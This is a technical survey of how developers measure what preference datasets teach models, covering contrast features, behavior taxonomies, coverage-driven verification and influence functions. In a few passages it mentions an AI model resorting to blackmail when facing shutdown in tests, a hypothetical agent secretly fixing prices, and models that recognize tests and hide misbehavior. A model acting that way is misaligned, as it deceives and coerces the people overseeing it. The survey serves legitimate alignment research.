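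$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

With shares of 70% and 20%, the accuracy is 75%, even if the marker has nothing to do with quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower it.

When Curci and colleagues generated responses with two Qwen3 models, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs. Responses from two OLMo 2 models had no such length bias, but on grade-school math problems, formatting alone separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones with an AUC of 0.83. For two other models, formatting separated them perfectly.

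Training a small OLMo 2 model on the original dataset, which drew on many models and an AI judge, raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points. Training it on responses rewritten by single pairs of models lowered the score by 0.1 on average. Because the number of models and the ranking method both changed, the researchers also tried nine models without a judge. Using nine models improved on single pairs for three of the four models they trained, but the gains were small (for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.8 to 2.0 points) and well below those from the original data, so unwanted contrasts are probably only part of the problem.

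### Starting from traits or principles

Instead of discovering contrasts, we can start from a list of traits. In Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), *Feedback Forensics*, an AI annotator marks which response in each pair shows a trait more, or that neither does. The toolkit then calculates a strength for each trait:

$$\text{strength}=\kappa\times\text{relevance}.$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the responses differ in the trait. Cohen's κ measures how much the human labels agree, beyond chance, with labels that mark which response shows more of the trait. Here, κ equals twice the agreement rate, minus one. Strength is relevance times κ. If the responses differ in politeness in 40% of pairs and people choose the more polite one in 70% of those, relevance is 0.4, κ is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and strength is 0.16.

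On LMArena data, structured formatting has a strength of 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, while refusal has only −0.05. The refusal figure is small because responses seldom differ in refusal, not because the preference is weak. Movva and colleagues found the refusal feature in 16% of pairs, with an effect of −31 points. Multiplying the two also gives −0.05, though the match is partly luck because the samples and methods differ. A developer who ranks traits by strength could therefore overlook the preference that did the most damage to safety.

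A list of traits makes comparisons easy. In a dataset labeled by several kinds of annotators, the preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30–0.32 among experts, 0.37 among other people, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. However, a list can omit traits that matter. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared PRISM participants' ratings with seven attributes they had been asked about beforehand. Length, formatting and refusal language were not among the seven, yet they were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as rough textual measures of the seven attributes were.

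In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) use a language model to suggest principles that would explain the label on a pair of responses, such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The model then uses each principle to choose between the responses in each pair, and the researchers keep the principles that best reproduce the original labels.

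Reversing every label in a set of human judgments tests whether principles extracted from the data capture its preferences rather than the model's own. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels by default. When given principles extracted from 65 of the reversed pairs, it agreed with the labels on 66% of 65 other pairs.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the top ten features and top ten principles from each dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general and missed the LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But 21 of the principles were still significant in a regression that included both lists, so they contained information that the features lacked. Principles derived from labeled choices also describe only expressed preferences, so they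 can't show that responses differed in a way that labelers were indifferent to.

### What the trained model learns

A contrast can predict labels without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability predicts a win rate 34 points lower, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found sustainability advice in answers about formal outfits and building a website, so the annotators were probably rejecting the advice because it was irrelevant.

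A model may still learn to avoid the subject. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) points out that DPO can lower its loss by relying on anything that predicts the winner, even if the correlation doesn't hold once the model is in use. So a correlation in the data can matter for predicting what the model will do even if it didn't influence people's choices.

Relabeling LMArena gave direct evidence that a contrast in the data affects the model. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, then trained a reward model on the relabeled data. The relabeling raised the reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on other subjects, including math and following instructions, did not change significantly.

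*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model before and after training on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features. The data was supposed to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17, such as eloquence, were possible distractions. *SEAL* then regressed the reward model's scores on all the features. Before training, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one that was otherwise similar. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points but remained, so part of what the model rewards came from earlier training.

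After training, the reward model disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs, including 8% on which it had agreed before. Many of these labels may have been doubtful. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. This doesn't prove that the labels were wrong, since two models can share a bias, but it suggests that a reward model can fail to learn a preference from labels that contradict the rest of the data.

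Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested whether contrasts predict changes in the language model itself. They ran a sparse autoencoder on the internal activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and grouped features that tend to occur together. For each group, they measured how much more often its features occurred in chosen responses than in rejected ones in Dolci, an open preference dataset. After DPO on Dolci, they compared the model's responses with its earlier ones. The changes predicted from these contrasts accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes. The analysis also found pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, and the trained model scored lower on safety. The main comparison used prompts from Dolci, so it shows how well contrasts predict behavior in situations the data covers.

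### How different the two responses are

A simpler approach is to measure how similar the two responses in each pair are. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, calculated the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings and found that paired responses were much more alike in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback. They then trained reward models only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8, expecting these to be more informative. This often helped a 350-million-parameter model, but models with a billion parameters or more did about as well on random pairs.

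One reason may be that a similarity score doesn't show how two responses differ. Two responses that differ only in the name they give for the South African president are very similar, yet a label on them tests accuracy alone. A long, polite, correct answer and a short, rude, wrong one have low similarity, but a label on them doesn't show whether length, politeness or accuracy determined the preference.

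Shen and colleagues also reversed 30% of the labels at random, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. The logistic model explains why the loss is small. If people choose the polite reply 88% of the time, random reversals lower that share to 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 65%. A reward model that learns this share still predicts that people will choose the polite reply. But the difference between the scores shrinks from 2 to about 0.6, so reinforcement learning with the same β would move the language model less, and accuracy alone can fail to show this loss of constraint.

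The relabeling experiment reversed at most 1,000 labels but had a much larger effect, because all the reversals involved the same contrast. An overall noise rate therefore can't reliably predict the effect on a particular behavior. The mix of contrasts can also matter more than the number of pairs. On safety tests, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF produced a better reward model than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

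### Choosing pairs by direction

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between two responses to choose training pairs. It subtracts the rejected response's internal representation from the chosen one's, which gives each pair a direction. It finds the main directions in the largest of several datasets and adds directions that occur only in the others. The algorithm then picks pairs one at a time, favoring those whose two responses differ strongly and in ways that the pairs already selected do not. It measures variety with a log-determinant, as the diversity scores for single texts do, and this measure is closely related to the determinant of an information matrix.

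The researchers tested this on 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets. They selected 10,000 or 30,000 pairs, trained two small models with DPO, and measured how often the models withstood four sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks:

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 10,000 pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 30,000 pairs | Gemma 3 1B, 10,000 pairs | Gemma 3 1B, 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 74.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
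| Random | 81.0% | 81.1% | 67.9% | 69.2% |
| Spread over clusters | 90.7% | 89.8% | 71.3% | 74.9% |
| DOG-DPO without the variety term | 90.8% | 96.1% | 72.7% | 76.9% |
| DOG-DPO | 95.6% | 96.6% | 76.5% | 77.3% |
| All 259,000 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

With 30,000 pairs, or 11.6% of the data, the Llama model scored within about a point of its result with all the data, and the Gemma model scored higher than it did with all the data. The variety term added four to five points at 10,000 pairs but less than one at 30,000. That makes sense if a larger selection includes most of the important directions even without the term.

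The method can miss conflicts between labels. It squares each pair's coordinates, so reversing a pair's label doesn't change its features along the shared directions. A dataset that rewards refusals and one that punishes them could therefore count as covering the same direction. This matters less when all the datasets are about safety and mostly agree, as they presumably did here. Zhang, Nian and colleagues acknowledge that in safety data the two responses usually differ sharply, and that they haven't systematically tested other kinds of data.

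### Rare contrasts and particular prompts

An autoencoder with 32 features has to use them for differences that occur often, because it learns by reducing its average error. A contrast in one of every thousand pairs contributes almost nothing to that average. Every feature that Movva and colleagues describe in the seven datasets occurs in at least about 1% of pairs. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, 1% is about 1,600 pairs, more than the relabeling experiment needed to change a reward model's behavior. Movva and colleagues also tried using more features, but these were more redundant and harder to interpret, and barely improved the prediction of labels. Label prediction is a reasonable test for a summary of the whole dataset, but a rare and dangerous contrast would hardly affect the result. *Inverse Constitutional AI* explicitly excludes rare contrasts by discarding principles that are relevant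 to less than 10% of the data, which is its default threshold.

A difference between responses can also be common in a dataset overall but missing from the prompts where it matters. Movva and colleagues embed only the responses, because adding the prompt did not consistently improve their predictions. Their method therefore groups refusals of dangerous requests with refusals of harmless ones, although a developer would want opposite preferences for the two.

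Preferences in different kinds of prompts can even cancel out across a dataset. Suppose the larger of two models uses a formatting marker in 70% of its math answers and 20% of its coding answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. If half of the prompts are math and half are coding, both models use the marker equally often, so it does not appear to predict the label. Within each subject, however, it predicts the label with 75% accuracy. Curci and colleagues point out that a model trained on the data can recognize the subject from the prompt and learn both shortcuts.

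Bhalla and colleagues address this by grouping the prompts as well. For each group, they measure how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones, then compare this with the rest of the dataset. They found, for example, that Dolci rewards going along with the user's speculative ideas about physics, and the trained model did so more often. Overall, predictions based on these group differences accounted for only 58% of the variation in how the model's behavior changed, compared with 90% for predictions based on the whole dataset. They attribute the gap to the size of the groups, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data and may have been too small to change the model noticeably. A developer who already knows which rare behavior matters can search for it directly and count the pairs that involve it.

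## How can coverage be counted against a list of behaviors?

A developer can list the behaviors they care about, sort the pairs in a dataset under them, and see which behaviors have few pairs or none. Such a list is a behavior taxonomy. It can include behaviors that the data lacks, whereas an autoencoder can only find contrasts that occur in the data.

### From a list to a count

It helps if each entry names both a situation and the behavior the developer wants in it, because a count of prompts alone can mislead. Here are four entries with made-up numbers:

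| Entry | Prompts about the situation | Pairs in which only one response shows the behavior | Labels that favor it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a polite apology for late work | 900 | 600 | 540 |
| Mention the maximum dose of a painkiller | 400 | 12 | 10 |
| Refuse to help with a break-in | 700 | 500 | 260 |
| Accept a shutdown while working as an agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dataset has 400 prompts about painkillers, but usually both responses mention the maximum dose or neither does, so the labels can provide little information about this behavior. The break-in entry has plenty of contrasts, but its labels are almost evenly split, which can happen when a developer merges datasets with conflicting preferences. The last entry is empty.

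A developer who wants a single figure can set a target of *m* pairs per entry and calculate

$$\text{coverage}=\sum_c w_c\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{n_c}{m}\right),$$

where *n_c* is the number of pairs with the relevant contrast and *w_c* the weight of entry *c*, with weights that add up to 1. The minimum prevents a surplus in one entry from making up for a shortage in another. With a target of 500 pairs and equal weights, coverage in the example is 51%. If the weights follow expected use, say 80%, 14%, 5% and 1%, it is 85%. Neither figure shows that the shutdown entry is empty or that the labels on break-ins conflict, so developers should report the empty, thin and divided entries as well.

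### Where lists come from

Many lists of behaviors are lists of harms. PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators checked responses for 19 categories of harm, such as white-collar crime. Benchmarks of harmful requests often divide harm more finely: SORRY-Bench has 44 unsafe topics, and AIR-Bench 2024 has 314 risk categories taken from government regulations and company policies. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a small model that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot. The company organized the model's training data under 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories, whereas earlier open screening models used about 9 to 14 categories.

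Other lists come from observed conversations. *Values in the Wild*, a study of Claude's conversations with users, sorted the values it found into four levels, one with 266 entries. Such a list reflects what a model already does with its current users, so it may omit behavior in situations those users have not yet created.

Researchers also take principles from the documents developers write about how their models should behave. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic drew its first substantive constitution for Claude from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for its Sparrow chatbot, among other sources. Anthropic phrased the principles as instructions for choosing between two responses, so a labeler could apply them to a preference pair. The current constitution favors broad values and good judgment over rigid rules. This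 makes coverage harder to count, because someone first has to decide which behaviors a value such as wisdom implies.

| List | Entries | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19 | Harm categories used by the dataset's annotators |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | Topics of unsafe requests |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 314 | Regulations and company policies |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | 2,940 | Subcategories of a company's own safety policies |
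| *Values in the Wild* | 266 | Conversations with Claude |
| Claude's current constitution | 211 | Values that researchers extracted from the text |

The number of entries in the list depends heavily on who divides the text. *C3AI* (2025) reduced 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 before training on them. *SpecEval* splits developers' published specifications into separate statements and writes test prompts for each one. A developer could sort its training pairs under the same statements and check whether the model fails most often on those with the fewest pairs.

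Short lists are easier to apply but can merge behaviors that a developer would want to treat differently. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (2025) compared two ways of classifying responses. With three categories (helpful, refusal and other), a classifier was right 96.1% of the time. Using five categories made it slightly less accurate but separated appropriate refusals from inappropriate ones.

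Convenience also affects the choice of list. *AprielGuard* (2025), another screening model, uses a list of 16 risks chosen partly because benchmark datasets were needed for testing. This makes sense for evaluation, but a list chosen because data exists for its entries will probably look well covered.

### Labeling errors and rare behaviors

Datasets are too large for people to sort by hand, so a language model usually assigns the categories. Suppose 160 of 160,000 pairs involve a rare behavior, and the model labels 90% of them correctly but wrongly includes 1% of all other pairs. It finds 144 of the real cases and adds about 1,600 false ones, so the count is about 1,740, almost eleven times the true number. For a behavior in 48,000 pairs, the same error rates give a count of about 44,300, which is only 8% too low. If the behavior were absent, the count would still be 1,600.

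The developer can correct for this if the error rates are known. With *s* the share of real cases that the model recognizes and *f* the share of other pairs that it wrongly includes,

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{observed share}-f}{s-f}.$$

But the correction is unreliable for rare behaviors. If people check 1,000 unrelated pairs and find ten errors, the estimate of *f* has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, or about 500 pairs, three times the number of real cases. Checking the pairs that the model put in the category works better. A random 200 of the 1,740 would contain about 17 real cases, which gives an estimate of roughly 144 with a standard error of 34. This check doesn't measure how many cases the model missed, so the developer also needs to search for those.

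Tuning a labeling model for overall accuracy may not help much with rare categories. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) sorts requests to Microsoft's M365 Copilot by user intent, using some categories that an algorithm found in ChatGPT conversations and others that product managers supplied. The researchers added examples of correct and incorrect classifications to the labeling prompt for as long as accuracy rose on a validation set without falling on a test set. But overall accuracy depends mostly on common categories, so it can rise while the counts for rare ones get worse.

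The reference labels can also be wrong. When Astroware reviewed prompts that benchmarks labeled harmful but its model seemed to have missed, it concluded that most were mislabeled. This conclusion benefits the company, but it is plausible for requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless.

### From 211 values to 49

The meaning of the earlier 74% coverage figure (49 of 66 values) depends on how Liu, Bhatia and colleagues narrowed their original list of 211 values.

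A language model tested each of the 211 values in three ways. The value had to be a single coherent trait, a reader had to be able to recognize it in one exchange without special tools, and a model had to be able to write a response that violated it without refusing. Of the 211, 106 passed all three tests. The researchers then removed four that were too specific to Claude or Anthropic and three for which violations were too hard to generate, and merged the rest into 66. These include giving honest feedback on creative work, preferring reversible actions, and treating instructions inside a user's document as text to analyze.

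These tests suited the experiment, which trained models on single values to see how other values changed. But they removed much of what a safety auditor would look for, including behavior that appears only with tools or over a long conversation, and refusals to help with weapons of mass destruction. The 74% therefore applies to values that are relatively easy to find in chat data.

Liu and colleagues took one pair per prompt from the English parts of the six datasets, 334,610 pairs in all. For each pair and each value, a language model gave the probabilities that response A followed the value better, that response B did, and that neither clearly did. They counted a pair as relevant to a value if the probabilities for A and B differed by at least 0.5. 275,377 pairs were relevant to at least one value.

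There were enough pairs in total to give each of the 66 values a set of 4,000, which would have taken 264,000 pairs. But too many pairs were relevant to the same values, and each pair could be assigned to only one value. An algorithm assigned pairs to the values they fit best while keeping the sets equal in size. The researchers chose 4,000 after comparing how many values they could keep at different set sizes.

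If the labels are right, 49 values each have at least 4,000 clear contrasts, even when each pair is counted for only one value. This doesn't mean the data lacks the other 17. One of them might have had 3,900 suitable pairs, or had pairs counted for a similar value instead, although a single pair can provide information about both. The threshold of 4,000 also isn't a known minimum for changing behavior, since Movva and colleagues changed a reward model's treatment of unsafe requests by reversing at most 1,000 labels.

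The count also ignores what the original labelers chose. The 49 values are therefore only preferences that can be measured, and the datasets may express the opposite of some of them.

Testing every pair against 66 values creates many opportunities for false positives. If each test had a 1% false positive rate and the errors were independent, 48% of pairs would be wrongly labeled relevant to at least one value. The labels must still contain a good deal of information, because training on the single-value sets moved models toward the intended values on average.

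### When principles conflict or don't decide

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) tested how often a list of principles settles which response is better. The 21 principles, such as "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech", came from a project that gathered the public's views on how AI should behave. For pairs of responses from PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, GPT-4o judged which response followed each principle better, or whether neither clearly did.

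Comparing two responses against a set of principles has three possible outcomes. In a consensus, at least one principle favors a response and none favors the other. In a conflict, two principles favor different responses. For example, a principle of helpfulness may favor "take an aspirin", while a principle of referring people to experts favors "see a doctor". Under indifference, no principle favors either response.

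The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favored a response favored the same one, or no principle favored either response. In both datasets, each principle favored neither response in more than half of the pairs. Adding principles would settle some of the undecided pairs, but Buyl and colleagues expect it would also create more conflicts.

Even when the principles agreed on a response, human annotators preferred the other one in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, but some of the disagreement is probably due to GPT-4o's judgments or to the list of principles. A consensus can rest on a single marginal principle. For example, in one HH-RLHF pair about mentally ill employees, the only principle that favored the rejected response was being confident in one's answers. GPT-4o's judgments rarely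 depended on the order of the two responses (0.7% of cases in HH-RLHF and 3% in PKU-SafeRLHF), but this consistency doesn't show that the judgments were correct.

A label that supports one principle can go against another, so a count of the pairs relevant to a principle doesn't show how many support it. In the HH-RLHF pairs where principles conflicted, labelers tended to side with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and against helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle won every conflict. A count of pairs relevant to free speech would therefore include many that train a model to favor another principle over it.

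A developer can count each conflict between two principles as a separate entry. With 21 principles there are 210 possible conflicts, and some never occur in the data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, rejecting cruelty never conflicted with supporting democracy, so no label shows which should take priority, and that entry would be empty even if each principle had thousands of pairs.

Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that no list can fully remove the need for judgment, because a general principle leaves open which facts matter and how much weight the principle carries in a given case. The final label doesn't record how the labeler settled these questions. Fixed pairs of responses also don't show how often a model would do something else, such as ask the user to clarify. This limits what a count can establish, but a developer can reduce the problem by splitting a broad principle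 into entries for specific situations.

### Crossing several lists

A dataset can cover every topic and every language while missing some topics in some languages. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) checked 20 safety datasets for material in Hausa, Swahili and French. Datasets advertised as covering a dozen or more languages often had little material in a particular one, and that material was sometimes machine-translated from English. They found no native-language material in Hausa or Swahili for self-harm or sexual content.

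They connect such gaps to how models respond to attacks. Translating a harmful request into a language with little training data used to work as an attack, but developers have largely fixed this. Attacks spread over several turns still produced harmful responses in roughly 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and language. These attacks can also work in English, so the results are only weak evidence that thin data might be part of the cause.

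Each added dimension multiplies the number of cells, so there are quickly too many to fill. A developer who distinguishes 20 topics, 5 user intents, 3 levels of tool access and 10 languages has 20 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 3,000 combinations, and adding 4 levels of severity makes 12,000. Even *HaloGuard 1.0*, with 1.26 million training examples in 46 languages, averages only about nine examples for each combination of subcategory and language.

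Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings, and they often test every combination of two settings instead of every combination of all of them. The example without severity has 455 such combinations: 100 of topic and intent, 60 of topic and tools, 200 of topic and language, 15 of intent and tools, 50 of intent and language, and 30 of tools and language. Adding severity raises the total to only 607. Each prompt fills six cells because it has a topic, an intent, a level of tool access and a language. If carefully chosen, 200 prompts fill all 455 cells. Reaching 500 preference pairs per cell would take 100,000 prompts, compared with 1.5 million for the full crossing.

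Pairwise coverage works well for software because many faults depend on only one or two settings, but alignment failures may depend on more. In the tests where Claude used blackmail, it had software tools, faced a shutdown, and had compromising information about an engineer. A dataset could include every pair of these conditions without including all three together. Developers can add three-way combinations for the situations that worry them most, but they again need to know which situations those are.

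### Coverage-driven verification

Engineers who test computer chips and self-driving cars use such maps in a method called coverage-driven verification. For a car, they choose dimensions such as weather, road type and the behavior of other drivers, then simulate random scenarios. They record which cells each scenario covered and whether the car failed, then run more tests on cells with few runs or many failures. As they learn more, they split cells and add dimensions.

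A 2026 proposal would use this method to align AI agents, including future ones that might run a company. The dimensions could include the agent's role and what tempts it to misbehave, such as profit or self-preservation. The proposal starts with combinations of two dimensions and varies everything else at random. Developers would write training stories for each cell, test the model, and write more stories about the regions where it fails. They would test again after reinforcement learning, which might undo some of the earlier training.

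Suppose an agent that runs a business secretly agrees on prices with a competitor. The developers would first vary the details of the scenario to see how widely the failure occurs. If the map already had a cell for price fixing, the cell probably had too few examples or was too broad, and they could write stories for the whole region. If the specification never mentioned price fixing, the map had no cell for it, so counting the examples in each cell could not have revealed the gap. Somebody has to decide what the agent should do and add this to the specification before writing examples and tests. The proposal treats these as different kinds of error, which seems right, because more data of the same kind can fix only the first.

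No experiment has yet tested the whole proposal. *HaloGuard 1.0* provides some evidence for generating data from a detailed list. The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score (which combines missed harms and false alarms) of 90.9 on seven benchmarks. That was higher than the score of any other open screening model in the comparison, including some with up to 27 billion parameters. But the company also wrote harmless counterparts to the harmful examples in every subcategory, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the detailed list. Classifying a prompt is also much simpler than running a business.

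The map seems more useful for deciding where to test than where to train. A count of examples doesn't measure constraint, since training on advice about ethical dilemmas in chat reduced Claude's misconduct as an agent even though the agentic cells were empty. Testing a cell measures behavior there directly, but it takes many runs. A developer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a cell's failure rate is below 0.1%, or about 600,000 runs for the 200 combinations of topic and language in the example.

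The proposal describes two further limits. Running a company involves so many kinds of situations that nobody can fix the dimensions in advance, and building a separate map for each type of business might be too expensive. The method also helps less against a model that recognizes tests and hides its misbehavior, because a low failure rate in testing is then weak evidence of how the model behaves in actual use.

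### Behaviors that nobody listed

A list can't reveal gaps that its writers didn't think of, and a longer list may still omit important behaviors. Onuoha and colleagues used six categories of harm, including hate speech, self-harm and misinformation. During their audit they found a carefully made Swahili test of whether AI agents commit fraud or leak personal information, which fits none of the six. Someone relying on those categories would miss this kind of harm. The test could also mislead a reader who saw nothing else into thinking that Swahili was well covered.

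Developers can revise a list when something goes wrong. Testers of self-driving cars search accident databases for scenarios they have overlooked, and developers of business agents could do the same with antitrust cases. Automated searches of the trained model can also find failures that the list doesn't cover. Developers can also look for missing entries in the training data. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 59,233 pairs were relevant to none of the 66 values, and reading a sample of them might reveal contrasts that the list lacks, though not behaviors that are missing from the data as well.

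The Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians also use for undiscovered species, can give a rough idea of how much is still missing from the list. It puts the probability that the next failure will be of a new type at about the share of failures so far whose type has occurred exactly once. If testers have found 500 failures and 40 of them are the only one of their type, the probability is about 8%. But the estimate applies only to failures that the same kind of search can find, so a low percentage doesn't rule out price fixing if the testers never simulate a business.

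## Can influence functions show which behaviors the data holds in place?

Counting the pairs for each behavior doesn't show how those pairs affect the trained model. The most direct way to find out is to remove a pair, retrain and compare the two models, but doing this for each of 160,000 pairs is impractical. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate how removing a pair would change it.

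### From one pair to one behavior

Let ℓ_i(θ) be the loss on pair *i* for a model with parameters θ, and let θ\* be the parameters that minimize the average loss over *n* pairs. The derivation has three steps.

1. Give pair *k* a small extra weight ε, so that training now minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta).$$

Removing the pair corresponds to ε = −1/*n*.

2. Find the new minimum, where the gradient must again be zero. The extra weight adds ε*g_k* to the gradient, where *g_k* is the gradient of ℓ_k at θ\*. Moving the parameters by Δθ adds about *H*Δθ, where the Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. These two terms have to cancel, so

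$$\Delta\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g_k.$$

3. Choose a score *f*(θ) for the behavior, such as how strongly the model favors a safe reply over an unsafe one. The score changes by about ∇*f*·Δθ, so removing pair *k* changes it by about

$$\frac1n\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}g_k.$$

For a preference pair, the gradient is

$$g_k=-(1-p_k)\big(\nabla r(x,y_w)-\nabla r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where *p_k* is the probability that the model gives to the actual label. In DPO, the gradient of the implicit reward *r* is β times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Influence functions therefore take account of contrasts, which diversity scores for single texts miss. For a linear reward, *H* is also just the exact information matrix divided by *n*.

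Suppose a reward model has a single weight θ, for politeness. Each of 100 pairs contains a polite reply and a rude one, and 80 of the labels favor the polite reply. The best fit gives the polite reply a probability of 0.8, so θ is 1.386 and *H* is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The gradient is −0.2 for each of the 80 pairs and 0.8 for each of the other 20. Removing one of the 80 should therefore change θ by −0.2/(100 × 0.16) = −0.0125, and removing one of the 20 should change it by +0.05. Refitting without the pair gives changes of −0.0126 and +0.0513, which are close to the estimates.

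The minority labels have four times as much influence because the model's predictions are further from them. This makes influence functions good at finding labels that contradict the rest of the data.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so a language model's Hessian is too large to write out, let alone invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) was the first large-scale influence-function study of language models. It covered models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest models analyzed this way before were image models with 300 million. Its approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices.

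In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min and colleagues adapted the method to reward models. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added weights. Even so, each gradient had 42 million entries, and storing them for 100,000 pairs would have taken 16 terabytes. They compressed each gradient to about 65,000 numbers while roughly preserving dot products. Compressing 100,000 gradients took 11 hours, and computing the influences then took 92 seconds. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) takes compression further.

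| Shortcut | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA weights only | Calculates gradients only for the added weights | Nothing if training changed only those weights, otherwise any effect through the others |
| Gradient compression | Projects each gradient onto far fewer numbers | Precision, especially for small influences |
| EK-FAC | Approximates the Hessian one layer at a time | Interactions between layers |
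| DataInf | Averages many simple inverses instead of inverting the average | Accuracy in large layers, where the worst-case error grows with the square of the layer's size |
| Plain dot product | Leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients | Any allowance for how many other pairs measure the same thing |

The last shortcut, a plain dot product, takes the least compute and can distort the results the most. Suppose 10,000 pairs test politeness and 10 test refusal, with labels split in the same proportions. Removing one refusal pair changes the refusal weight a thousand times as much as removing one politeness pair changes the politeness weight, but the dot product gives both pairs the same influence.

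Dot products can still be slow to calculate, because every pair needs its own gradient. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues needed ten hours to calculate them for 5,000 pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model. They replaced the dot products with two quantities that need no gradients: DPO's implicit reward margin for the pair, and how much lower the pair's loss is under a second model trained on the validation set. This took five minutes, and 70–78% of the pairs selected this way overlapped with those selected by influence.

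### Finding bad labels

Min and colleagues tested whether influence can detect two biases in human labels, a preference for long answers and a preference for sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They made two versions of a set of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, reversing 6.56% of the labels in one to favor longer responses and 4.17% in the other to favor more sycophantic responses. For each version, they trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and calculated every pair's influence on a validation set without the bias. The length validation set had 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was both helpful and short, and the sycophancy set had 171 pairs.

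Influence functions identified the reversed labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy (0.5 is guessing). Measures based on distance from the validation examples or on the reward model's uncertainty reached about 0.6. At the same false alarm rate, influence functions also had a higher detection rate than GPT-4o, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

Influence functions also helped find errors in the original labels. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful estimated influence to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. They judged 38 of the flagged pairs to be correctly labeled, so deleting all 100 would remove a lot of good data.

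The results depend heavily on the validation set. Fifty pairs were enough for good detection, but a validation set from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, lowered the AUC for length to 0.62. This is a problem for measuring influence on situations unlike the training data, which is usually where coverage is in doubt.

Removing harmful pairs seems to help only a little. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. Removing the 10% of pairs that looked most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, which is about one standard error with their 1,000 test pairs. Removing the 30% that looked most helpful had a much larger effect. Accuracy fell to about 56% when they used the Hessian to choose the pairs, and to chance when they used plain dot products. The two methods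 largely agreed on which pairs were most harmful, but agreed little more than chance on which were most helpful.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that preference pairs with middling influence scores are better training data for DPO than the pairs scored as most helpful. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third. With the lowest third, the model got worse at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. With the highest third, the loss on test pairs fell at first and then rose, a sign of overfitting. With the middle third, the model improved steadily. They explain that a validation set reflects human preferences imperfectly, so training on pairs that match it too closely fits the model to its quirks. Selecting from the middle with their faster method used 50–64% of the pairs and raised win rates by an average of 13.6 points over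 training on all the data.

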